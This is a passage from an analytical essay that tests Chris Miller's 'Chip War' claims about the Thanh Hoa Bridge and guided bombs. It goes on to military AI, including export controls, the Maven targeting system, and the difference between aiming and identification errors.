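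Flamm's evidence counts against any claim that Soviet engineers could not make a good chip, but it counts less against Miller's point about production. A spy agency needs a few excellent chips, while an air force needs many thousands that it can expend in weapons. Miller said at the Carnegie Council that making a few things is often easier than making many, and Flamm himself writes that poor quality and short supply hurt Soviet civilian industry most.

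Miller also cites the more recent wars in Syria and Ukraine. In the British Army Review interview, he says that by Israeli and American estimates at least 80 per cent of the Russian air force's munitions in Syria were unguided. He adds that Russia had some fairly precise missiles in Ukraine but failed to knock out Ukrainian command and control in the first days of the war. The second example is awkward for an argument that rests on chips, because Russia failed despite having these missiles.

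Most of Flamm's other objections concern economics. He thinks Miller neglects the way chipmakers' costs fall as they gain experience, which protected the companies that started early, and skips many of the Cold War defence programmes that supported them. He also finds Miller inconsistent about export controls, which the book treats as overrated against the Soviet Union but powerful against China. Other reviewers question the book's point of view. The Chip Letter's *Chip War* says the book is written from the perspective of an American policymaker, and Monthly Review, a socialist magazine, praises it but reads it as a history of monopoly capitalism. Flamm does not discuss the bombing of Vietnam, and the London Review of Books reviewer accepts the story of the bridge as confirmation of the chip's importance in war.

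### Guided weapons before the chip

Armies were using guided bombs fifteen years before anyone made a chip. Coonts and Tillman write that in the Second World War the German air force used radio-guided weapons that could sink battleships. Gillespie includes a photograph of a bridge in Burma that American airmen destroyed with Azon, a bomb steered by radio. Watts settled on 1943 as the start of modern guided weapons, though he had expected to date them from the 1980s, or at the earliest from the laser-guided bombs of 1968 to 1973.

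These early weapons show that a bomb could hit a bridge without chips, though not that chips were unimportant, since the weapons were scarce and worked only some of the time. Watts also points out that neither the German Fritz X nor the first Paveway bombs needed exact coordinates, because a person who could see the target guided the bomb to it.

The Americans soon stopped building on this start. After 1945 the Air Force concentrated on nuclear war, in which a warhead can miss by a wide margin and still destroy its target. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, in 1965 the service had only two types of guided missile for ground targets, one of which worked only against radar. The Navy's submarine crews adopted guided torpedoes over the same period, starting before the Second World War ended.

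Watts attributes the difference to how freely the target could move and whether unguided weapons were a workable alternative. A submerged submarine can turn, dive or climb, so a torpedo running straight at a fixed depth had little chance of hitting it. A tank moves only across the ground, and modern tank guns are so accurate at 3,000 to 4,000 metres that American tank crews still relied on them when Watts was writing. Bridges and buildings do not move, and pilots could compensate for the inaccuracy of unguided bombs by dropping more of them.

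If Watts is right, the timing depended on military need at least as much as on electronics. His explanation fits the cases well, but he drew it from them, so the fit is not an independent test. The explanation also doesn't show why bombers continued to neglect guided bombs after 1972, when crews had already shown how much better these were than unguided bombs.

### From Vietnam to the offset strategy

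Miller thinks the bombs were neglected because the defeat overshadowed them. The US Department of Defense's *Gradualism on Trial*, an Air Force history, partly supports him. It concludes that thinking about air power lagged behind the technology and that persuasive victories for precision bombing were still far off when South Vietnam fell.

Watts gives two other reasons for the slow adoption of laser-guided bombs. Fighter pilots prized individual skill in dive bombing and easily found grounds to ignore a weapon that made it less important. The bombs also needed clear air, a serious drawback in Europe, where the Air Force expected to fight the Soviet Union. Both reasons might have slowed adoption even if the United States had won the war.

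The bombs had also attracted attention inside the armed forces, which had dropped more than 10,000 of them in a year. By the mid-1970s the strategist Albert Wohlstetter was considering accurate conventional weapons as a possible alternative to nuclear ones. Miller acknowledges that there were specialists like Wohlstetter, and two of those he describes had influence at the Pentagon.

Andrew Marshall, an analyst, imagined fast intelligence gathering, better command systems and missiles that could home on their targets with almost perfect accuracy. William Perry, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who took charge of the Pentagon's research and engineering, saw that smaller and cheaper computers would make this possible. According to *Chip War*, the Pentagon invested in guided missiles that used integrated circuits instead of vacuum tubes, in satellites that could broadcast location coordinates anywhere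 on earth, and in research on the next generation of chips.

Flamm gives much the same account of the offset strategy's origins. American planners believed the Soviet Union had more weapons, and they wanted to use semiconductors to build better ones. They therefore had a motive and a means for the strategy without the Thanh Hoa Bridge. Vietnam was a useful example of what guided weapons could do, but there is little evidence that the bridge was a cause of the strategy.

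Miller also gives more than one account of who first foresaw precision warfare. In the book, Perry and Marshall have the idea in the 1970s. In the British Army Review interview, he says that the Soviet General Staff understood precision warfare before Pentagon officials did, and that the Americans learned about it by reading Soviet analysis in the 1980s. Watts's account suggests that people in both countries were working on the idea. By the early 1980s, Soviet theorists were writing about "reconnaissance-strike complexes", networks of sensors, automated command systems and precision weapons that might approach the destructive power of nuclear arms.

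Such a network needed far more computing power than a Paveway bomb did, but Marshall believed that new methods and forms of organisation would matter more than the technology.

### The 1991 Gulf War

The first American stealth bombers struck Baghdad early on 17 January 1991. Miller says the war went exactly as Soviet theorists had expected, because disrupting Iraq's command and control mattered more than manoeuvring armies. Weldon Word later received an award for inventing the Paveway.

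*FAB*, an online history of the chip industry, reports that 92 per cent of the bombs dropped in the Gulf War were unguided, citing the official Gulf War Air Power Survey. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 72,000 bombs dropped by B-52s alone. The guided bombs could still have done most of the important damage, since an air force saves them for targets that justify their use.

Bloomgarden and Conetta compare how many 2,000-pound bombs it took to hit a target of 6,000 square feet in three wars. It took 9,000 in the Second World War, 176 in Vietnam, and either 30 unguided bombs or one laser-guided bomb in the Gulf War. On these figures, guidance reduced the number thirtyfold, but changes in aircraft, tactics and bomb sights had already reduced the number of unguided bombs needed 300-fold since the 1940s. Some of that improvement also came from computing, because onboard computers helped pilots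 decide when to release their bombs.

The figure of one guided bomb per target proved too optimistic in practice. In *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) found that manufacturers and the Pentagon had made many claims about laser-guided bombs and other advanced weapons that were overstated, misleading, unverifiable or inconsistent with the data. GAO calculated that each destroyed target had received, on average, 0.8 to 43.9 tons of guided munitions and 6.7 to 152.6 tons of unguided ones, depending on the type of target. The higher guided figure is equivalent to about forty-four 2,000-pound bombs. Because the totals include both kinds, it is also hard to tell which did the damage. Cloud, smoke, dust and humidity interfered with the sensors, as they had in Vietnam.

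GAO's conclusions were controversial. In 1996 it had already advised the Pentagon to reconsider its planned mix of guided and unguided weapons, and an Air & Space Forces Magazine editorial that year, *GAO Launches a Dud*, replied that worse military advice was difficult to imagine. POGO's *High Tech Weapons in Desert Storm*, also sceptical, credits more than half of Iraq's equipment losses to the A-10, the Air Force's cheapest combat aircraft. But many of the A-10's attacks used the Maverick, a guided missile, so this is weaker evidence against guided weapons than it looks.

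Some targets were hard to destroy without guided weapons. Watts estimates that even a bomb designed to penetrate concrete needs an accuracy of about three to four metres to break into a hardened aircraft shelter consistently. He dates the Air Force's wholehearted acceptance of guided weapons to the 1991 Gulf War, nineteen years after the bridge fell. Some senior airmen still doubted into the mid-1990s that the United States would ever fight mainly with precision weapons, and Watts found signs of resistance among Navy attack pilots as late as 2001.

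In 1999 American aircraft attacked Serbian targets with a new weapon, the Joint Direct Attack Munition, which steers to a set of coordinates using satellite signals. It could hit targets through cloud, and nobody had to keep a laser on them. A complete 2,000-pound version cost less than $33,000, about a sixtieth of the price of a Tomahawk cruise missile. This weapon fits Miller's argument better than the Paveway, because it depends on computing in both the bomb and the satellites. The offset strategy also included investment in these satellites. But keeping them in orbit was expensive, and Watts thought this helped to explain why no other country had matched the American system by 2007.

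### Gillespie's explanation and Miller's reply

Gillespie, who was an Air Force major when he wrote his history, is at least as enthusiastic about guided weapons as Miller. He agrees that lasers and integrated circuits were decisive in developing them, but denies that the weapons followed naturally from the technology. In his view, American defence policy needed an alternative to nuclear weapons that were too destructive to use, military doctrine turned this need into particular weapons, and war supplied urgency, requirements and money.

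The early history of the Paveway supports Miller's last point. The Army lost interest in laser homing because it had no enemy tanks to fight in Vietnam, while the Air Force had bridges and guns to hit. Without the war, someone would probably still have built a laser-guided bomb, but perhaps years later and for a different target.

Wartime demand cannot be the whole explanation either. American airmen wanted accurate bombs in the Second World War and in Korea, and tried radio-guided ones in both, but they lacked the laser, among other things. Miller comes close to accepting this mixture of causes in the British Army Review interview. He says semiconductors did not necessarily deliver the change in warfare by themselves, but that it would have been impossible without chips throughout military systems. He also says it is hard to call any technology revolutionary or evolutionary.

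The slow adoption of guided bombs weakens Miller's case only if a turning point must produce quick results. He could reply that 1972 showed what had become possible and air forces then took a generation to change their habits. The combat trials of 1968 support this reply, because the bombs were already accurate enough for many targets. Watts sees a profound difference between wars in which most munitions miss and wars in which most hit, but he admits that a revolution lasting six decades could just as easily be called evolution, and he leaves readers to decide.

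The reply also creates a problem for Miller, because the longer the delay after 1972, the more of the eventual change must be due to later developments, such as satellites, all-weather bombs and the networks that supply them with targets. Watts came to think that he could not study guided weapons apart from those networks, because an accurate bomb is wasted without equally accurate information about where to send it. The Thanh Hoa Bridge did not pose that difficulty, since American planners had known its position since before the first raid.

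## From guided bombs to military AI

Few writers seem to argue directly from the Thanh Hoa Bridge to AI. Miller comes closest, because *Chip War* tells the story of the bridge and also claims, as quoted in a Claremont Institute review, that "the future of war will be defined by computing power". The journalist Jeffrey Stern compares the Paveway with AI in interviews about *The Warhead* (2026), his history of the bomb. David Hambling's *Swarm Troopers*, a book on small drones excerpted on the blog Isegoria (2024), dates the revolution in guided weapons from the bridge. Dougherty's *Beast in the Machine* (2026) briefly mentions Vietnamese bridges before discussing AI targeting.

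Others reason from chips or from precision weapons in general. Miller now usually does too, and neither his 2024 lecture on chips and AI nor his 2025 Senate testimony mentions the bridge or the Paveway. Doubts about what happened at Thanh Hoa therefore do little to weaken most arguments about military AI, which need to be tested against their own evidence.

### Miller on AI and export controls

In the 2024 lecture *Chip War 2.0*, Miller argues that companies have built better AI systems by training larger ones on more data, which takes more and better chips. Armed forces use such systems to fly drones and to sort satellite pictures, for example to tell a truck from a tank. Miller concludes that the country with the best chips, data centres and trained people is likely to have a head start in military AI. Miller calls this a bet, and notes that Google and OpenAI are making the same one.

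The US government acted on this argument in October 2022, when it restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. According to Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), officials said they wanted to cut off the supply of chips used in China's military modernisation and surveillance.

Most weapons use old, simple chips that China can already make. Miller accepts this objection in Noahpinion's *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, an interview given soon after the controls began. But he says the advanced chips are often in the networks and data centres that guide weapons or train their software. The HIMARS rockets that Ukraine fires do not need such chips, but they depend on sensors and processors that pick out their targets. He also says that no single missing chip would halt China's military modernisation. Engineers can design around a poor chip, though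 the result will perform somewhat worse, use more power or be less reliable.

The Paveway is weak evidence for this argument because it did little computing. In Miller's modern examples, much of the computing happens far from the weapon and before anyone fires it.

By late 2025 Miller thought the controls were working. In his Senate testimony, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Miller 2025), he cited median estimates that China could make less than 5 per cent as many advanced chips as the West in 2026 and 2027. He warned that large sales of American chips to China would undermine this lead. *Chips and Chokepoints* (Regan 2026) reports him saying in a lecture that China might already lead the world in AI if the controls did not exist.

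### Guarding access to chips

Others put the case more strongly. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, said computing power would likely decide the AI competition with China. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a Washington think tank, compared selling China advanced AI chips to selling the Soviets rockets during the moon race, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). Kumar (2026), in *The Endless Chip War*, says that denying chip technology to the Soviet Union crippled its precision weapons and caused it to lose the Cold War.

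Kumar cites *Chip War* for this, but Miller puts much of the blame on the Soviet decision to copy Western chips and on the difficulty of making them in quantity. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom, the West's Cold War export-control system, finds that it did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union and that today's controls leak in a similar way. If so, the Soviet Union obtained much of what it wanted and still could not use it on a large scale. The controls may have made catching up slower and more expensive, but they can hardly be the only reason the Soviet Union stayed behind. Wessner (2026) similarly concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that the present controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead.

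Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2021) bears on how much a lead in chips would help an army, and how soon. They class AI with electricity and the computer as a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, spreads into many uses and brings its full benefits only after people redesign other things around it. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies likewise change military power across many activities, after a long delay, and partly by making civilian industry more productive.

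They test this on electricity. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but by 1914 only about half the British battle fleet had guns that a central director aimed and fired electrically. Radar became important only in the 1940s. They also compare Britain with Russia, whose weak electrical industry left its forces short of equipment and trained operators. One of the two main Russian armies at Tannenberg, a crushing defeat in 1914, had just twenty-five telephones. Yet Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines, a narrower technology, so general backwardness does not fully explain the electrical gap. The comparison is clever but imperfect, because Russian submarines also depended on German engines. The test also covers only electricity and two countries.

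Ding and Dafoe write that if AI follows electricity's timetable from the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. The use of AI in the 2026 war with Iran does not refute this, because a technology can be used in war decades before it is fully adopted. Navies first used radio in war in 1904, sixteen years after Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves, but air forces did not fully adopt it until the late 1930s. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that adoption may be speeding up, though, and AI has improved so quickly since they wrote that their date now looks late.

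Ding and Dafoe's argument partly supports export controls. If military strength depends on a country's whole AI industry, denying chips to that industry could weaken the country's army even though few weapons contain them. But Ding and Dafoe also think a wide pool of engineers who can apply AI matters more than a few star researchers, so chips alone would not be enough. Miller is closer to this view than the title of his book suggests. He told the Senate that he expected AI to transform many industries over many years, and most of his testimony was about the economy, electricity and skilled workers.

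Another difficulty, according to Kreps (2026) in *The Integrated Circuit and the Future of AI Leadership*, is that governments often lose influence over technologies they helped to launch. Jack Kilby invented his integrated circuit at Texas Instruments in 1958, while the Army was paying the company to shrink electronics. The Air Force then sponsored two equivalent computers, one with 9,000 separate components and the other with 587 integrated circuits, and paid the company to produce chips at scale. Within about a decade, calculators and other commercial products were taking over as the main source of progress. Kreps sees similar tensions emerging around AI.

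Miller's remarks to the Carnegie Council support her view. The Pentagon used to make its own chips but stopped more than a decade ago because of the expense. An advanced chip factory costs about $20 billion, twice as much as an aircraft carrier, and is out of date within a few years. Every advanced American fighter now contains chips that only Taiwan can make.

Even so, a government that no longer directs an industry may still be able to block its exports. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and China has been unable to buy them since 2018. But this power depends on allies. Squatrito, reviewing *Chip War*, notes that export controls tie the United States to its partners in the Netherlands and Japan.

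Scharre (2026) doubts that the United States can keep the sort of lead in AI and drones that it once had in stealth and precision weapons, because affordable versions are reaching smaller states and armed groups. The war in Ukraine supports that view. Steve Feldstein, a former American diplomat, credits drones with helping Ukraine to hold off Russia's invasion (Hendrix 2026, *Steve Feldstein on Bytes, Bullets, Blood and Borders*). Ding and Dafoe reject the idea that general-purpose technologies level out military power, since owning one dynamo does not electrify an army. Both views could be right about different weapons, because a small country can buy cheap drones without being able to build the data centres and networks behind a large targeting system.

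Controls may also make a conflict between the United States and China more likely, even if both governments feel safer, as Miller acknowledged at the Carnegie Council. When each country tries to depend less on the other, fewer businesses have a reason to lobby for stability.

### Cheaper force, more often used

The second inference from guided bombs to AI is about politics. Stern (2026), in *How This Precision Weapon Reengineered Modern War*, argues that the Paveway made American leaders more willing to use force. Crews could drop it from further away, at less risk. It was cheap, and its accuracy made presidents worry less about killing civilians or starting a larger war. Stern says the bomb was "almost arguing for its own use", meaning that having it led officials to consider strikes they would otherwise have ruled out.

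He thinks it also left decisions to fewer people. His example, in the podcast *How Smart Bombs Enable Dumb Wars* (Bateman and Stern, 2026), is President Reagan's raid on Libya. The administration did not notify Congress, and many people in the White House did not know about the raid. A president could not have kept it secret if he had first needed to move several battalions into position.

Stern compares the Paveway with AI in two ways. The bomb's engineers wanted to spare both pilots and civilians, and he suspects that people who build AI are just as well-meaning and just as bad at seeing the harm their work may do. He also imagines a young operator whose screens all show that a building is a terrorist base and the weapon is ready. The operator only has to say no, but is under immense pressure not to interfere. The second comparison is more useful because it shows how human approval could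 become a formality.

Some of Stern's supporting facts are wrong. In the written interview he dates the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which delayed the GPS satellites, to 1988 and the Libya raid to the early 1990s, but both happened in 1986. He also says that the 2003 bombing campaign in Iraq, in which almost 70 per cent of the munitions were guided, killed more people than the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki combined. On the podcast he changes the claim to civilian deaths in the first six months or year of the war. Neither version fits the documented deaths. Iraq Body Count, a project that compiles reported deaths, recorded roughly 7,000 civilians killed during the invasion, while estimates for the two atomic bombings start at around 110,000.

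Stern adds that civilians made up a larger share of the casualties in 2003 than in 1991, when only 9 per cent of munitions were guided. That does not show that guidance was to blame, because the wars differed in other ways. In 1991 the coalition was trying to drive Iraq's army out of Kuwait, while in 2003 American troops fought their way into Iraq's cities to overthrow its government.

His broader claim, that precision weapons may have caused more civilian harm than they prevented, is possible but very hard to test, as he admits. Suppose guidance cuts the civilian deaths in an average strike from ten to two. The total stays the same if leaders then order five times as many strikes, and rises if they order more. Researchers can try to count the deaths per strike, but they can't observe how many strikes the same leaders would have ordered without guided bombs. The United States bombed North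 Vietnam for years with mostly unguided bombs, so inaccuracy was no great obstacle to a long air war. And after 1991, the United States no longer had to fear a Soviet response.

Records of presidents' meetings could help if they showed officials rejecting a strike with unguided bombs and then accepting it with guided ones. The Libya raid is suggestive, but Stern himself says it also depended on longer-range aircraft.

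With AI, the argument seems stronger for the number of strikes within a war than for the decision to start one. Dougherty reports a 2019 warning by the US director of national intelligence that, on current trends, American agencies would need more than 8 million people to analyse images. If software does much of that work, a shortage of analysts no longer limits the number of targets. Jon Bateman, the podcast's host, makes a related point about Gaza, where enough strikes could flatten the territory even if each one was, as Israel says, precise and based on specific intelligence.

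### Maven and the air war against Iran

Dougherty argues that once almost every weapon hits, combat becomes a contest to find the enemy, and the side that finds more targets sooner may win in the opening hours. He quotes General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, who said in 1995 that American air forces might one day engage 1,500 targets in the first hour of a conflict.

The American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, put some of this into practice. The United States used the Maven Smart System, an AI targeting system. Arquilla (2026), a long-standing defence analyst, writes in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that it is meant to combine nine kinds of sensor data, including video, radar and intercepted signals, with historical databases. In the opening weeks, the campaign hit around 500 targets a day. Arquilla concludes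 that strategic air power failed again, even with AI.

One disappointing campaign doesn't show that Maven was useless, since the results might have been worse without it. But finding targets faster helps to win a war only if destroying them brings victory closer. The United States, for example, brought down the Thanh Hoa Bridge in 1972 but still lost the Vietnam War.

On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school. Stern wrote in April that it killed at least 175 children and teachers. Arquilla, citing Amnesty International, wrote in August that it killed 150 people, including 120 children. Neither explains the difference. Arquilla adds that air strikes hit nearly two dozen more schools and ten hospitals in the following weeks.

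Arquilla writes that AI was blamed for the disaster because it had relied on records older than the school, which opened about ten years earlier, but he does not say who reached that conclusion. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard facility. In his account, people approved the strike, but nobody checked the old data against recent satellite images. Stern does not mention Maven in connection with the strike. He says only that it was presumably an intelligence mistake, because the building had once been a military facility. An out-of-date target list could have caused the same error without any AI. AI's part in the strike remains an allegation, since neither writer cites an inquiry that has established it. On the page Arquilla cites, Amnesty complained in June that accountability was delayed.

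The American government's public position, stated by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, was that this was the most precise air campaign in history. Arquilla thinks the strikes on schools, homes and hospitals undermine that claim. But if Hegseth meant only that bombs landed where crews aimed them, even the bomb that hit the school could count as precise.

Arquilla blames the mistakes mainly on speed. At 500 targets a day, he calculates, each would get just under three minutes of consideration, and at the Air Force's goal of 1,000 an hour, less than four seconds. These figures assume that one team examines the targets one after another. Fifty teams working in parallel around the clock could spend more than two hours on each of the 500. Planners also usually choose the targets for the first day of a campaign well in advance, so haste is a less convincing explanation for the school than for later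 mistakes. His worry that people defer to the machine does not depend on these figures. He sees the same tendency in Gaza, where Israel used an AI system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", to recommend targets.

### Aiming and identifying

The comparison between the Paveway and Maven fails because the Paveway made bombs land closer to the aim point, while an AI targeting system affects the choice of the aim point itself.

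Suppose a database lists a building as a barracks, but it became a school ten years ago. A crew drops a bomb with a CEP of 20 feet and destroys the school. A bomb with a CEP of two feet would have destroyed it too. An unguided bomb with a CEP of 400 feet would probably have missed, though it might have killed people elsewhere. Better guidance cannot correct this kind of mistake, and it makes a crew more likely to hit the wrong building.

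The problem also grows with the number of targets. If 2 per cent of the buildings on a list are wrongly identified, a campaign that strikes 500 of them a day will hit about ten wrong buildings daily, even if every bomb hits its aim point.

Some guided missiles can already distinguish an aircraft from the flares it drops as decoys, and Dougherty writes that choosing a target from among other objects is "only a short step" further. That may be true of tanks and ships, which look different from most things around them. It is much less true of buildings, because a school and a barracks can look alike from above and differ in who uses them.

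Engineers also find identification errors harder to measure than misses. In the Florida tests, Texas Instruments could measure each miss and look for its cause. After a strike on a wrongly identified building, an aerial photograph may show a destroyed building at the chosen coordinates, just as the planners intended. The planners learn of the mistake only if someone finds out who was inside.

AI could reduce such errors as well as cause them. Software could compare every entry on a target list with recent satellite images and flag any building whose use seems to have changed. Arquilla says nobody made this check before the strike on the school. The Paveway's record shows how accurately a bomb can hit, but it offers almost no evidence of whether software would make this check reliably, because the bomb's crews could see the bridge and nobody doubted what it was.
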